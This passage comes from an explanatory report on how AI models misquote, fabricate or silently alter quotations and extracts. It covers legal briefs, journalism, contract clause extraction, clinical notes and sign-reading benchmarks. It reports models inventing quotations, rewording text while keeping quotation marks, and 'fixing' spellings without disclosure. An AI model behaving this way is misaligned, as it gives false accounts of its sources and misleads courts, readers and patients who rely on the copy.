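| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

The first three models answered about equally well but differed greatly in how often they also identified the evidence. Ma and colleagues call a correct answer with wrong evidence an attribution hallucination. They attributed only 1% to 5% of failures to boxes with imprecise edges. Boxes on the wrong page or around the wrong passage accounted for 35% to 52%, and most of the remaining failures were wrong answers.

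But a model that is bad at writing coordinates could also draw a box around the wrong paragraph, even if it used the right one to answer. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested this possibility on 719 of the questions with six open models. The models quoted their evidence verbatim instead of giving coordinates, and separate software found the matching part of the document.

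The open models located at most 8% of the necessary passages when they gave coordinates, compared with 26% to 47% when they quoted. Quoting also reduced the share of correct answers with inadequate evidence from 82–97% to 39–65%. Much of the open models' failure therefore came from the coordinate format. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well with coordinates, so models can learn the format.

Liu and colleagues also searched with the question and the model's own answer instead of its quotations, and three of the six models did better this way. The quotations still led to some passages that this search missed. In one example, an exact row quoted from a table led to the right table, while the question and answer led to a similar paragraph on another page.

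The search software matches by similarity, so it can also locate a quotation that the model has reworded. This helps a reader find the evidence but makes the method unsuitable for checking wording. The software always returns some part of the document, so even an invented quotation gets a plausible location. A product that used the software could show a quotation beside a highlighted paragraph that doesn't contain it.

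### False quotations in a book and in newspapers

When people use a model to research or edit their own writing, its misquotations can end up in print. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effect on what people believe, came out in May 2026. Within a week, the New York Times reported that it contained quotations that AI had made up. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that 26 quotations did not hold up under scrutiny. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language.

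Rosenbaum believes that the AI "fixed" some quotations during 15 months of editing. This is plausible, because models often make unrequested changes to code, and a request to polish a chapter doesn't exclude the quotations in it. But Rosenbaum also says that the journalist Kara Swisher never said what the book attributed to her, which sounds more like invention than editing. Without the successive drafts and chat records, it's impossible to tell how each false quotation arose.

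The book went through five editorial rounds with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says the obvious AI errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source, were easy to catch, but some errors that read cleanly survived. An editor reading for sense and style has no reason to question a fluent quotation that fits the argument, so finding an error in one requires checking it against the source.

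*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a list of mishaps kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, reports an error at the New York Times similar to the one at Ars Technica. The newspaper published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him, though he hadn't used those words.

Other incidents on the list concern different problems. The Australian site Crikey took down articles because a writer had broken its rules by using ChatGPT for editing, and the Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it. The Mississippi Free Press published a column by an author who didn't exist. The number of entries on such a list is therefore a poor measure of how often AI alters quotations.

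Case reports can't establish that rate, even when they involve quotations, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted quotations were published without error, or with errors that no one noticed. The total number of quotations also matters, since 26 false ones would be about half of the quotations in a book with 50 but only about 5% in a book with 500. Some errors are more likely to be found than others, because a prominent speaker may notice that she never said the words attributed to her, and opposing lawyers have a reason to look up quotations in court filings, but few people check a quotation from an obscure report. A rise in reported cases could mean that models misquote more, that more writers use them, or that more readers check quotations.

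### Copyright limits on quotation

Some assistants may paraphrase because their developers have told them to. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright, and in November 2025 a German court held that ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics infringed copyright. Developers therefore have a reason to limit how much text their products quote, whether from memory or from a web page.

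In 2026, users posted what they described as the hidden instructions of several assistants. The text attributed to ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Thinking allowed at most 25 words verbatim from any one source, apart from lyrics and Reddit posts. It also set a default limit of 200 words per answer on all material drawn from any one web page, including summaries. The instructions for Claude reportedly banned quotations of 15 words or more, allowed one quotation per source and told the model to paraphrase by default. These are users' copies, not official documents, so they may be incomplete, and the limits may have since changed.

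An assistant with a limit like this can still avoid misquoting by quoting a shorter piece, marking where it has cut the text, or paraphrasing without quotation marks. The risk arises when a user asks for key quotations and the instructions favour paraphrase, because rewording a sentence while keeping the quotation marks appears to satisfy both. The union leader's sentence about pay cuts, which has 21 words in the BBC's report, would fit within the limit reported for ChatGPT but not the one reported for Claude. Perplexity's version, under the heading "Key Quotes", replaced most of the important words with synonyms. A model steered away from the original wording would be expected to do this, but there's no evidence that Perplexity had such a limit. None of the studies above tested whether limits cause misquotation by asking the same questions with and without a limit and counting the false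 quotations.

Rewording also doesn't reliably protect against copyright claims. As Lemley and Cooper explain, a copy can infringe without being identical. An assistant that swaps synonyms into a long passage could therefore misquote the source and still expose its developer to a lawsuit.

Length limits can also apply before the main model receives any text. According to a user who cited leaked source code, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has a smaller model read each web page it fetches and pass its findings to the main model, with quotations capped at 125 characters, or about 20 words. If the main model then gives a longer quotation from that page, it can't have copied all of it from what it received, even though the tool did open the cited page.

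## Quotations and extracts in law and medicine

A misquoted statute can affect a ruling before anyone notices the error, and a miscopied dose can reach a patient. By contrast, a newspaper that misquotes a politician can print a correction the next day.

### Why lawyers need the exact words

Courts interpret statutes as written, down to the punctuation. A Maine law exempted certain food-handling tasks from overtime pay, ending the list with "packing for shipment or distribution". In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), a federal appeals court had to decide whether the exemption covered a dairy's drivers, who distributed milk but didn't pack it. A comma after "shipment" would have made distribution a separate exempt task, and the drivers would probably have lost. Without it, the phrase could refer to packing alone, so the court found the law ambiguous and sided with the drivers. The dairy later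 settled for $5 million. Many style guides recommend that comma, so a model might add it when copying the statute, which would remove the basis of the drivers' argument.

A contract binds its parties to the words they signed, so a dropped "not", as in the imaginary lease, can appear to create a right that nobody granted. Lawyers also quote earlier court decisions for the exact test a party must meet, and changing "may" to "must" in that test turns a judge's option into a duty.

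### False quotations from real cases

The best-known AI errors in court filings are citations of nonexistent cases, which anyone can expose by looking them up. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) observed that the problem is now often false quotations attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise. In that case, a federal appeals court fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 for a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Fifteen of the quotations were attributed to court decisions, and the other misquoted the opposing side's brief.

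The court called all 16 quotations fabricated, but at least one is close to a real sentence. In *Fox v. Vice* (2011), the Supreme Court limited a defendant's recovery to the portion of "his fees" that "he would not have paid but for the frivolous claim". Hersh's brief has "their fees" and "they would not have incurred", which barely changes the meaning. By contrast, one of the five misstatements reversed the outcome of a case by claiming that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had overturned a sanctions award, when it had upheld the award. A count of "fabricated quotations" in court orders can therefore include lightly reworded quotations as well as invented ones.

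Hersh said she had mistaken "paraphrased summaries" for the courts' own language. The judges couldn't find any such summaries and concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief. Nobody established whether the software had quoted from memory or reworded text it had retrieved.

Asking a model to correct its own quotations doesn't necessarily help, because it can only guess again unless it opens the original court decisions. The AFP news report *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. It had seven quotations that either didn't appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and the judge fined the lawyer $1,000.

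### Removing the quotation marks in Leiske v. Kidd

In January 2026, the defendants in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, reported that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented citations, quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' counsel, Richard Rollo, acknowledged that the brief had been through a generative AI tool without a proper check, and filed a corrected version. In an order issued on 1 July, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) found that Rollo had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis".

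Her example was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real case about using a company's money for personal benefit. The corrected brief still cited it for the principle that people who manage a company for others almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's, an idea that appears nowhere in the decision. Once the quotation marks were gone, a program that compares quotations with their sources would have nothing to check, but the sentence would mislead the court as much as before.

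According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, which he used to draft and condense arguments. He left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November 2026, Will ordered him to pay $2,500. She did not penalize the firm, which required experienced lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. A request to condense an argument could easily lead a model to shorten the quotations in it, but this can't explain the Perconti citation, because the decision contained no such principle.

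Judges have rejected similar defences in other cases. In December 2025, lawyers in Oregon deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law attached to them, which a federal court called a coverup, according to the legal data company Vaquill. In *An v. Archblock*, a 2025 Delaware Court of Chancery case, a man representing himself argued that some of his quotations were "paraphrased rather than verbatim" but that the principles were sound. Will, who also decided that case, wrote that she would have been inclined towards a milder outcome if he had been forthright.

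### What the count of court cases includes

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited list of such decisions. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 cases in late November 2026. In October, when the total was 2,184, Vaquill counted 1,492 cases from the United States, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

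The total combines invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented decisions, and a single entry can include all of them. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, records ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. Earlier analyses give some idea of the proportions:

- Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) ranks fabricated citations as the most common type up to December 2025, with false quotations among the other frequent ones.
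- Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, reports that 91% of 342 US cases up to October 2025 involved invented cases or citations.

By Burton's figures, at most 9% of the cases involved false quotations but no invented authority, though many of the other 91% may have contained false quotations too. Both analyses mostly cover the period before the shift that Elrod described. Courts may also miss more false quotations than invented cases, because finding a false quotation requires reading the decision as well as looking it up.

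The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth, up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. This is plausible, but court decisions lag behind the filings they concern. Rollo filed his brief in January and learned his penalty in November, so recent decisions partly reflect how lawyers used older models. Charlotin also keeps adding decisions as he finds them, which could raise the latest figures.

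Not every listed case establishes that AI was the cause. Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. Vaquill found that the AI tool was listed as "Implied" in 321 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and as "Unidentified" in 145. In one Australian entry marked "Implied", the court said only that a man might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. The barrister Lee (2026) also counts suspected and confirmed cases together in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

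The rules of a separate tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, exclude judgments that don't establish where a false citation came from. The tracker still listed *State v. Smith*, a Nebraska decision of December 2026 in which the lawyer denied using generative AI to write the passage and the court didn't determine the cause. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the tracker's entry reported the denial accurately but named generative AI as the system involved. The denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't used, but people were inventing and garbling citations long before chatbots.

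### Legal research tools

Companies that sell research software to lawyers have used retrieval-grounded generation to reduce such errors. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 with about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support it. The products' hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%, a range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites. GPT-4, without a legal database, had a rate of 43%. The products tested are now more than two years old, and the figures aren't misquotation rates, because an answer could count as a hallucination without quoting anything.

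In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI published a comparison of ChatGPT and three legal research products. The four systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers answering the same questions scored 69%. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters weren't among the vendors, so the results can't show whether the products in the earlier study had improved. The test scored whole answers on accuracy, sourcing and usefulness, so a reworded quotation could have gone unnoticed in an otherwise good answer.

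More recent research suggests that errors are less often obvious inventions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test in which the legal AI company Harvey had models write court briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Retrieval doesn't rule out inventions. Vaquill notes that in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk persists even with tools from trusted legal technology providers.

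### Extracting clauses from contracts

Extracting a clause is closer to pure copying, because the contract is in the model's input and the right answer is a stretch of its text. The standard dataset for testing this is CUAD, which contains 510 commercial contracts in which lawyers highlighted 41 kinds of passage, such as limits on liability. *ContractEval* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 4 commercial and 15 open models. The commercial models did better overall, and the open ones more often answered that there was no related clause when the contract contained one. For a company about to sign, that answer can be worse than a badly copied clause, because it gives nobody a reason to check the contract.

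Liu and colleagues also found that letting models reason first made their extracts more concise and relevant but less correct. They suspect that the models overcomplicated simple tasks. Similarly, in the sign-reading experiments described earlier, some thinking models corrected more misspellings than their ordinary versions.

Scores on such tests are weak evidence of verbatim accuracy, because they often measure overlap. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two passages share by the number that appear in either:

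$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a clause has 60 distinct words and the model's extract leaves out a "not", which changes the meaning. If the score is the share of the clause's distinct words that appear in the extract, the extract gets 59/60, or about 98%. If the clause has another "not" that the extract keeps, it gets 100%. A test of verbatim extraction would need to report separately whether the model found the clause, started and stopped in the right places, and copied every character in between correctly.

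People also make mistakes in this work. In a February 2025 test by Vals AI, which asked for specific information from legal documents, the best product scored about 75% and the lawyers about 71%. A human baseline like this helps people decide whether to use a tool, but it doesn't measure whether the software's errors were as harmful as the lawyers'.

### Doses, test results and findings

Medical records are full of short items that context can't supply. A sentence about blood pressure tablets may suggest the name of the drug, but not whether this patient takes 5 mg or 10 mg. Suppose an imaginary record reads "Potassium 5.9. Takes ramipril 5 mg daily. No chest pain." A model extracting the key facts could go wrong in several ways:

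| Error | What the extract contains | Possible consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | No potassium result | Nobody follows up a high reading |
| Changed value | "Potassium 3.9" | A high reading looks normal |
| Reversed finding | "Chest pain" | Unnecessary heart tests |
| Unsupported addition | "Allergic to penicillin" | The patient gets a less suitable antibiotic |

An omission leaves a gap that a careful doctor might notice. A changed value leaves no gap, and 3.9 is an ordinary potassium result.

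Ntinopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested 18 language models on 50 invented medical notes, with 450 items for each model to extract or classify. Eight models got more than 98% right, and the best, Claude 3 Opus, got 99.5%. An older type of language model, trained for narrower tasks, got 74%. Models can therefore extract facts from short, tidy notes very accurately, and the models in this test are now old. But real records contain scanned letters, contradictory entries and years of copied text. An overall accuracy score also combines omissions with changed values, so it doesn't show how often a model altered a number instead of leaving it out.

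### From speech to clinical notes

Many doctors now record consultations and let software write the notes. The software first transcribes the speech, then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a note, so an error can arise at either step.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on 13,140 short recordings. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or made up personal details. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in recordings with longer stretches without speech.

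The link with pauses fits the earlier account of transcription. Like a vision-language model reading a faint page, Whisper predicts text from a signal, and silence provides little evidence against the text its language prior makes likely.

In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a medical transcription tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. The tool deleted the original audio for data safety, so doctors could check a transcript only against their memory.

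Asgari and colleagues (2025) examined the second step, in which GPT-4 wrote notes from consultation transcripts. Clinicians checked the notes sentence by sentence, across 18 combinations of prompts and workflows:

| Error | Frequency | Share that could affect diagnosis or treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 16.7% |
| Unsupported or contradictory content | 1.47% of note sentences | 44% |

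The percentages in the middle column have different denominators, so they don't show that omissions were twice as common. A good note leaves out the small talk in a transcript, and the clinicians counted only missing information that mattered. Unsupported content was much more likely to be serious than omissions. About 43% of it was fabricated and 30% was negation, where the note contradicted what someone had said. Multiplying these shares by the overall rate gives about 0.6% of note sentences with fabrications and 0.4% with negations. The scheme has no separate category for changed numbers, so it provides no rate for altered doses.

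Better prompts reduced the serious errors, and Asgari and colleagues report that their best versions made fewer than earlier studies had found in doctors' notes, though those studies had different patients and definitions. In a more direct comparison at a San Francisco hospital (Williams and colleagues, 2025), reviewers assessed 100 discharge summaries written by doctors and a GPT-4 model's summaries of the same hospital stays. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the doctors' averaged 1.82. Reviewers rated the two sets about equally good overall, so these ratings were a poor guide to the number of errors. Both studies used models that are several generations old.

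### Whether medical sources support the answer

A medical chatbot can also cite a page that doesn't support its advice, even when it makes no copying errors. *SourceCheckup* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures this automatically. A language model splits each answer into separate statements, software downloads the cited pages, and the model judges whether any of them supports each statement. Its judgments agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

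Wu and colleagues applied the method to seven models and 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If each answer had three statements, each with an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only 34% of answers would be fully supported, but roughly half were. Unsupported statements therefore seem to cluster in certain answers, perhaps because the search found the wrong page.

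Human authors also cite badly. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, repeat the estimate mentioned earlier that about 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate. These "quotation errors" are unsupported claims, not altered wording, so the figure can be loosely compared with SourceCheckup's 30%. However, the 25% covers citations in journal articles, while the 30% covers statements in answers to health questions.

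Judging whether a source supports a claim is also difficult. In the dataset that Sarol and colleagues used, human annotators' agreement on whether a citation was accurate was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With their better method, Gemini 1.5 Pro found 113 of 220 known errors. The same method marked 34% of 2,898 citations of heavily cited papers as wrong. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the method missed about half of the known errors and could also reject valid citations.

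Invented references are a newer problem. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Nature that citations were often inaccurate before generative AI, but that fabricated ones are "a whole different problem". A reader can check an inaccurate citation against the article it cites, but can't do so if the article doesn't exist.

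## Which deviations a model should flag

Someone relying on a copied dose or clause can learn of a change by comparing the copy with the source, which few people have time to do, or from a flag. It isn't obvious which changes deserve one. A developer could choose among three policies:

- mark every deviation where it occurs
- mark only material alterations
- copy the source exactly and report suspected errors in it separately

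A model that marks every deviation doesn't have to judge which ones matter. Most readers of the Constitution don't care about "chuse", but it is evidence for someone studying eighteenth-century spelling, and a model rarely knows what its reader needs. If each mark also records the original wording, readers can undo the changes.

The argument for marking only material changes is that readers have limited attention. A lawyer who has to read 40 notes about altered commas may overlook the one about a missing "not". But the model then has to decide which changes are material, and it will leave unmarked any that it wrongly considers harmless. Many editors would have seen no harm in adding a comma to Maine's overtime law, though the absence of that comma was central to a lawsuit over overtime pay.

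If a model copies a source exactly and reports suspected errors separately, a mistaken suspicion does little damage. Suppose 1,000 prescriptions include 10 wrong doses, and a model suspects 28 doses, 8 of which are wrong. If it silently changes all 28, it fixes at most 8 and spoils 20 that were right. If it copies them all exactly and reports its suspicions, a pharmacist has to check 28 doses, but the model has introduced no errors. However, a separate report can get lost when someone pastes the text elsewhere.

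### How editors, lawyers and reporters mark changes

The opinion in the Masson case is itself a good example of careful quotation. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the interview tapes with the usual marks:

| Mark | Example from the opinion | What it tells the reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brackets around a letter | "[j]ust to hide his Jewishness" | Someone changed the letter, here probably from a capital |
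| Brackets around a word | "put it [in]" | Someone supplied the word |
| Ellipsis | "a public liability. . . . They liked me" | Words are missing |
| [sic] | "an in, [sic] possibly, gratuitously offensive way" | The oddity is in the source |

[sic] marks a place where the copy is accurate but looks wrong. The other marks show that the text was changed, but not always what it said before. Janet Malcolm's "wrong man" quotation had no ellipsis where she cut the hint that the archive might take Masson back. With an ellipsis, readers would have known that something was missing, but not that the missing words affected the meaning of his next sentence.

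Scholarly editors have a way to keep both versions. The Text Encoding Initiative, which maintains a widely used markup standard for editions, lets them record an original spelling beside a modern one:

```xml
shall <choice><orig>chuse</orig><reg>choose</reg></choice> their Speaker
```

A second pair of tags, `sic` and `corr`, is for apparent errors, so an editor doesn't have to call an old spelling a mistake. Because software can show either version, a reader can hide the marks without losing the information.

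Lawyers have begun to mark fewer of their changes to quotations. A court opinion often quotes an earlier opinion that quotes a third, and the brackets, ellipses and nested quotation marks pile up. In 2017 the lawyer Jack Metzler proposed removing them and putting "(cleaned up)" after the citation. A writer who uses the label promises that the changes were only for readability, but readers can't see where they are and have to trust the writer's judgment of what is harmless. That trust is hard to justify when a model drafted the brief and nobody checked it.

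News agencies have strict written rules about changing quotations. The Associated Press tells its reporters not to alter them even to fix minor grammatical errors. It also avoids [sic] and prefers a paraphrase when the wording is awkward. Reuters allows a reporter to delete a redundant word or clause, provided the sense stays the same. Practice may be looser. According to a New York Law Journal column on the Masson case, most journalists change quotations much of the time, without malice.

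### Why materiality is hard to judge

People can disagree a lot about whether a change matters. In the Masson case, a trial judge and a majority of the appeals judges ruled that none of the six disputed passages needed to go to a jury, but the Supreme Court ruled that five of them did.

In the sixth passage, Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that he took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better". On tape, Masson said that he "just liked it", and the Court considered the difference immaterial. Another passage concerned a lecture that Masson ended by calling psychoanalysis sterile. The article quoted him as saying, "I don't know why I put it in," but on tape he said he put it in because he believed it. Malcolm said that some of their conversations were never recorded. According to MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a jury found some of the statements false and one defamatory,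 but not written with the recklessness that libel requires.

The Court thought the only workable way to distinguish tidying up a quotation from changing it further was to ask what a reasonable reader would take it to mean. This supports judging alterations by meaning, but the Court was deciding when someone should pay damages. An altered date that injures nobody's reputation isn't libel, though it could make a historian's chronology wrong. The Court also accepted that a journalist might correct an obvious slip, such as one name said in place of another, but an archivist would want the slip preserved.

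Under the opinion, meaning includes what is conveyed by "the manner or fact of expression", so a model that corrects a speaker's grammar can make a material change if the correction alters the reader's impression of the speaker.

### The policies applied to four requests

A reporter asks a model for the key quotation from an imaginary council leader's emailed statement: "The bridge will reopen in Febuary, irregardless of the cost." A model that marks only material alterations might silently write "February" and "regardless". The first change is trivial, but the second makes the speaker sound more careful than she was. Marking both words with [sic] would be accurate but could look like mockery. The best answer gives the exact sentence and tells the reporter, outside the quotation marks, that both words appear that way in the original. The reporter can then apply the newspaper's own rules,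 perhaps by paraphrasing.

A **diplomatic transcription** of a manuscript keeps the original's spelling, punctuation and abbreviations, and usually its crossings-out. If the model flagged only material changes, it could alter these details without saying so, even though the user asked for them to be kept. Exact copying is the right default, but the model can't leave all its doubts for a separate report. It needs to mark an unreadable word where it occurs, because otherwise the transcript would either leave the word out with no sign that it was there or replace it with a guess.

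When a user asks for a cleaned-up interview transcript, an exact copy fails the request. Marking every change is little better, because removing one word in twenty from a 9,000-word interview can leave up to 450 marks. The model should state its editing policy and mark only the changes that fall outside it.

But a hedge is easy to mistake for a filler word. On tape, Masson called his last sentence "possibly, gratuitously offensive". Removing the stray "in" from that remark only tidies it, but removing "possibly" turns a concession into an admission. A model cleaning up speech should leave words like "possibly" and "I think" alone unless they are plainly verbal habits, and should keep every negation, number and name. It should also keep the verbatim transcript.

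Suppose a prescription for arthritis clearly reads "methotrexate 10 mg daily". Patients with arthritis normally take this drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. A model that copies the prescription exactly and reports the suspected error gives the pharmacist both the real text and the warning. Neither marking all deviations nor marking only the material ones does this. A model that copies "daily" has no deviation to mark, and one that writes "weekly [original: daily]" marks its change but still replaces the doctor's instruction with its own guess.

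The flag has to appear beside the dose, since a note at the end of a long document could come too late. It should also make clear whether the doubt is about the instruction itself or the model's reading of it. "The page reads 'daily', which is unusual for this drug" gives the reader a reason to call the doctor, but if the flag is "This word could be 'daily' or 'weekly'", the reader has reason to check the page again first.

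| Request | Mark every deviation | Mark only material alterations | Copy exactly, report separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News quotation | Accurate but can seem unkind | May improve the speaker's language | Best |
| Diplomatic transcription | Works if the marks keep the original | Defeats the purpose | Best, with marks for unreadable words |
| Cleaned-up interview | Hundreds of marks | Best, with a stated policy | Doesn't do the job |
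| Suspicious prescription | No warning if the copy is exact | No warning if the copy is exact | Best, with the warning beside the dose |

The best default is to copy the text exactly and put a report close to it. The main reason to depart from this is a request to change the text.

### One notice or a mark at each change

Readers of an edition marked "spelling modernised" know not to treat any spelling in it as evidence of the original. They can't recover "chuse" from it, but they won't believe that the original has "choose". Such a notice works well when a simple rule defines the changes. "Edited for clarity" is much weaker because it could cover almost anything. "We removed filler words and repetitions, and changed nothing else" is more useful because someone with the recording can check it.

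A notice can also be untrue. After her article appeared, Malcolm told a newspaper that Masson had said everything she quoted "almost word for word", and that the "almost" referred to corrections of syntax. Five of the passages in the case differed from the tapes in much more than syntax. The article itself carried no notice. The Court observed that readers might take quotations less literally if a writer acknowledged, for example, recreating conversations from memory.

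Models have difficulty applying rules consistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected only some of the misspellings in the Uruguayan records, so neither "original spelling kept" nor "spelling modernised" would have accurately described its transcripts. Until a model applies a rule reliably, a notice describing the rule gives readers false confidence, and marking each change is safer.

### What developers ask of their models

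The leading developers publish documents on how their models should behave. These mostly state general values, so applying them to quotation takes some interpretation.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that corrects a spelling and presents the result as a transcription isn't being truthful about what it did. But this definition doesn't settle whether the model must mention every correction or only those the reader would care about.

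Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone "really" wants". A model does this on a small scale when it corrects the spelling in a transcript because it assumes the user would prefer that. The Spec also has a rule on side effects. Under the version introduced in September 2025, agents should minimise irreversible actions and disclose them, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. An agent that overwrites a file with a slightly altered copy would seem to break this rule. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision moved it to a level that users can override.

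The revision also removed much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment when their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A more instructive example would be whether to modernise "chuse" in a quotation for a school worksheet.

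Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective framing. That would rule out the spliced lease clause, even though every phrase in it is genuine. The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so Claude can quote a false claim without lying, but when it uses quotation marks it asserts that the source contains those words. The constitution also says that Claude, when fixing one bug, should point out others without necessarily fixing them, which is very close to copying a source exactly and reporting its errors separately.

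Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, a model should fail a task rather than work around its rules, THE Journal reported. If one of those rules limited transcription to legible text, the model would have to leave a gap instead of guessing. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Even a specific instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Gardella and colleagues used a far more detailed prompt for the Uruguayan records than any of these values, yet models still corrected words and filled gaps.

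### Flags that readers ignore

People stop reading warnings when there are too many. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. They were right to override some of them, but a doctor who dismisses most alerts is more likely to dismiss an important one.

The same could happen with marks in a text. Suppose a transcript has 200 marks, and 2 of them are for changes in meaning. A reader who checks 20 marks at random has only a 19% chance of seeing at least one of those 2.

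This is a good argument against displaying every mark in the same way, but not against recording every change. If the model lists 10 changes to words and numbers separately from 190 changes to spelling and punctuation, the reader can check all 10. A program can do much of this sorting, because it can recognise a changed digit or a missing "not" without understanding the document. Sorting by form would wrongly put the comma in the Maine law in the longer list, but a lawyer who knew that punctuation mattered could still find it there.

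False alarms add clutter. If a model flags 95% of misspelled words and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones, a 500-word page with a single misspelling will get about five false flags for every true one. A model that reports suspected errors therefore needs to flag correct words very rarely.

### Whether models notice errors

A model can't report an error that it doesn't notice. The ReViCo benchmark tests how well vision-language models find and fix text errors in photographs of signs, menus, product labels and other everyday scenes. Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, introduced it, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ReViCo*, added newer models. The test set has 730 Chinese and 499 English images, some of them without errors. The results below come from asking each model directly to look for errors:

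| Model | Flagged images that really had an error | Faulty images flagged | Faulty images fully corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 48.1% | 26.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.0% | 67.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 69.6% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | 97.4% | 72.0% |
| Seed-2.0 (ByteDance) | 85.9% | 95.3% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o almost never raised a false alarm but missed more than half of the faulty images. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed very few, but about one in five of the images it flagged had no error. A warning that a page contains a mistake isn't much use to a reader who still has to find it. GPT-5.4 flagged most of the faulty images but fully corrected only about a quarter of them. It identified 35.8% of the individual wrong words or characters, compared with 86.0% for Seed-2.0.

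Zhang and colleagues compared people and models on a sample of 200 images, half of them faulty. People fully corrected 82 of the 100 faulty images, and the best model tested corrected 57. But the sample left out GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Seed-2.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Seed-2.0 corrected over 70% of the faulty images in the full test, so the gap has probably narrowed a lot. The test is also harder than ordinary proofreading, because the annotators chose errors that a reader can spot only from the surrounding scene, such as "SEAL" on a sign that should say "SALE".

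Asking a model to describe the scene first often helped, and nearly doubled Qwen3-VL-235B's score for locating errors, from 24.5 to 47.3 out of 100. But in the experiments with misspelled signs described earlier, the scene made models more likely to correct the spelling silently. Context that helps a model find errors it is asked to report can evidently also lead it to hide them from the reader when it transcribes.

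Zhang and colleagues also trained small models to do better, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that earn a higher score, or reward. A model earned 1 for recognising that an image had no errors. When it reported errors in a faulty image, the reward was

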